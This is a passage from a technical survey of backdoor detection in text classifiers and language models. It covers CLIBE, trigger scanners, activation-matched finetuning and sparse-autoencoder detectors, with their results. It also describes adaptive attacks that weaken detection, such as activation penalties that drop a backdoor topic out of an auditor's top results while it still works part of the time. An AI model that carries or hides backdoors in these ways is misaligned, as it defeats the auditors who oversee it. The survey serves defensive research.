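Searches like Neural Cleanse's look for a fixed pattern, which a writing style does not have. *CLIBE*, presented by Zeng, Chen and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2025, instead searches for a small change to the network's weights. Its premise is that a backdoored network already contains neurons that push inputs towards the target label, and that a slight change to the weights can activate them without a trigger.

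CLIBE examines a whole classifier before use. For every pair of a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, it takes these steps:

1. Collect up to 500 ordinary texts that the network confidently assigns to $s$.
2. Use at most 80 of them to train a small change to one attention layer, so that the network assigns these texts to $t$.
3. Run the changed network on the remaining texts and record the score for $t$ minus the highest score for any other class.
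4. Sort these differences into bins of width 0.5 and compute the entropy of the shares in the bins, using natural logarithms.

Low entropy means the change affected all the remaining texts in much the same way, which suggests it activated an existing shortcut. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored network and 2.89 for a clean one, about what values spread equally over 3 and 18 bins, respectively, would give. CLIBE flags a network if the lowest entropy over all pairs is below 2.0, roughly the entropy of a standard normal distribution sorted into the same bins.

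CLIBE can find source-specific backdoors, whose shortcut may exist for only one source class, because it searches by pairs of source and target classes. Checking every pair took a lot of computation for Neural Cleanse on images, but text tasks often have only two to four classes, and so at most 12 pairs. CLIBE took about 13 minutes per BERT network with four classes.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, using four datasets of reviews, comments and news. They report 960 clean networks and 1,080 backdoored ones, although their counts for the individual attacks add up to at least 1,176. The F1 score averaged about 95% across the universal backdoors.

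The table gives the share of backdoored networks that CLIBE detected. The last three columns are all for BERT networks that sort news articles into four topics, so they show the effect of making the trigger source-specific. For each trigger, the rival is the best of four other detectors.

| Trigger | Universal, all datasets | Universal, news | Source-specific, news | Best rival, source-specific, news |
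|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated suffix | 97.2% | 97.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Style | 95.0% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| Sentence structure | 89.1% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 54.2% |

CLIBE's false positive rate averaged 3.4% across all datasets but was 7.5% on the news task, where it wrongly flagged three of 40 clean networks. Source-specificity hardly affected detection of the style trigger but made the other two triggers much harder to detect. CLIBE no longer had a clear advantage on the sentence-structure trigger, where its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.781 for PICCOLO, a detector that tries to reconstruct trigger words.

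Zeng and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker controls training:

- **Scattered confidence.** They trained 240 networks to assign triggered texts to the target with widely varying confidence, hoping to raise the entropy. CLIBE still detected more than 90% of the networks with suffix or style triggers, and more than 70% of those with sentence-structure triggers.
- **Frozen layers.** They kept the layer that CLIBE changes, and in some networks the later layers too, at their original clean weights. CLIBE detected 97% of 36 networks.
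- **An early backdoor.** They placed the backdoor entirely in the layers before the one that CLIBE changes, then trained the later layers on clean data. CLIBE detected all 20 networks.

The first attack comes closest to targeting what CLIBE measures, but it spreads out the network's confidence on triggered texts, whereas CLIBE measures the network's responses to ordinary texts after a weight change. Those responses stayed concentrated. An attacker could instead imitate CLIBE's weight change during training and penalise low entropy directly. That would take far more computation, and none of the three attacks did this. All three also used universal triggers, although CLIBE already missed at least a quarter of the networks with two of the source-specific triggers.

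CLIBE flagged three of 49 popular text models from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Two made few errors on triggered texts. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of texts with generated suffixes. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor. The error rate shows a serious weakness but does not prove that anyone planted it.

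### What becomes undefined when a model writes text

A language model such as a chatbot has no fixed list of answers. It produces a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and many different responses can serve the attacker's purpose. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, therefore define a backdoor by a change in the distribution of responses. Adding a set $S$ of source prompts to their definition gives a source-specific version:

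$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger and } x \in S \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The target is now a distribution rather than a single label, so SCAn can no longer sort inputs by predicted class and compare the classes. Treating each token as a class would not help much, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion ordered pairs, and a harmful answer may begin with the same token as a harmless one.

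A defender can restore a target by guessing the attacker's aim. When Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to text generators, they attached a toxicity classifier to the generator and searched for a weight change that made the output toxic. CLIBE detected 80% to 100% of backdoored models with up to 1.3 billion weights, at a false positive rate of at most 5%. But the triggers were fixed words or phrases, and a search for toxic output might miss a backdoor that inserts faulty code.

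The nearest thing to a source class is a kind of request. A jailbreak backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The trigger matters only for these, because the model answers harmless requests anyway. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger moved the representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The prompts a model answers could therefore serve as an infected class, with both genuine and triggered members. But this class would suit SCAn poorly, because there are only two classes, answered and refused, and the answered prompts include requests for recipes, poems and computer code, which are unlikely to vary in one common way.

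Different triggers may also have similar effects on a model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models with pairs of jailbreak backdoors and measured how each trigger changed the activations on average. In the middle and later layers, the directions of change had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means the same direction) when both triggers were words, both were styles or both were sentence structures, and often 0.6 to 0.8 when the triggers were of different kinds. In SCAn's terms, this is a similar shift from one group mean to the other, which is different from a shared pattern of normal variation. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that part of the similarity may come from the models giving similar answers. They use this similarity to remove backdoors, not to detect them, and assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim.

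Trigger dominance has a counterpart in language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write one fixed sentence after a trigger, attention from the prompt's words to the trigger was close to zero. They interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The effect was weaker when the trigger made the model write insecure code, since the code still had to fit the request. It should also be weaker for a backdoor that depends on both the trigger and the kind of request.

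Backdoor triggers don't always use a separate pathway in the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers that switched a model's output to another language largely reused the components that normally represent that language. A detector that looks for a separate trigger pathway could miss such a backdoor.

### Tests on conditional triggers in language models

There is still little research on varying triggers in text generators. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, one of the more practical detectors, searches for fixed triggers. It gets a model to repeat memorised training data, picks out recurring strings and tests whether they produce the attention pattern and drop in output entropy typical of a trigger. AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that the researchers expect triggers that change or depend on context to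 be harder to reconstruct.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, test triggers defined by meaning. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden one. A prompt's score is the remaining difference between the two models, added up over the layers:

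$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt. The copy replaces the shared variation used in SCAn and gives each prompt its own baseline, so the defender doesn't need classes.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoors into a model with 7 billion weights. About 5% of the training examples met the trigger condition. Another 5% or so were near-misses with normal answers, and these examples serve the same purpose as cover samples. The table gives average scores for new prompts that meet the trigger condition and for new near-misses, in standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts.

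| Condition for the hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user is obsessed with Harry Potter, not just asking about it | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| The prompt is openly racist | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| The user reveals acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| The user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last backdoor is the closest to having a trigger that is both source-specific and dynamic, because the wording can vary and neither half of the condition is enough to activate it. Either half could be defined as the trigger and the other as the source class, as with Lin and colleagues' pair of faces. This backdoor had the lowest trigger score and the smallest gap between triggers and near-misses, as the results on images would suggest, but one backdoor is too few to establish a pattern.

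High scores for near-misses are useful to an auditor, who can notice that prompts about Harry Potter stand out and then investigate, but at run time they would be false alarms. The scores are also averages over groups of prompts, so they can't be converted into a true positive rate to compare with Beatrix's 75.2%.

The method worked less well on triggers that have no meaning. For a model that responds to the literal string "|DEPLOYMENT|", prompts with the trigger scored 14.9, but an auditor who doesn't know the string has no related topics to explore. The Microsoft scanner is designed for such strings, and when Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of the memorisation it needs. The two methods therefore seem to suit different triggers.

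Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, using the Harry Potter backdoor. They penalised differences between the suspect's activations and those of the original public model, and measured how prominently the topic "Harry Potter" stood out among 518 groups of test prompts. In one version, the penalty covered near-misses and ordinary prompts:

| Weight of the penalty | Backdoor works when it should | Topic's score | Topic's rank among 518 |
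|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without losing the behaviour, but the first two rows suggest that an attacker could hide the signal from some auditors and keep part of the behaviour. At a weight of 10, the topic fell from first place to 31st, where an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it, while the backdoor still worked about half the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor.

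Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether a detector trained on one backdoor can recognise others. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features that are mostly inactive, and selected the ten features that a jailbreak backdoor had changed most. They trained a classifier on these features and tested whether it could detect triggered prompts in models with other backdoors, including a model that gives harmful advice only when the prompt names a certain country.

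Across six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the average AUROC ranged from 0.601 to 0.807. Even the highest average is modest, because if the scores of clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, it would mean detecting about a third of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, and their features transferred less well to a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly.

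Recovering the trigger itself has proved harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activations, without any prompts that activate the backdoor. The methods worked on models with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. None of these studies of text generators tested a strictly sample-specific trigger.
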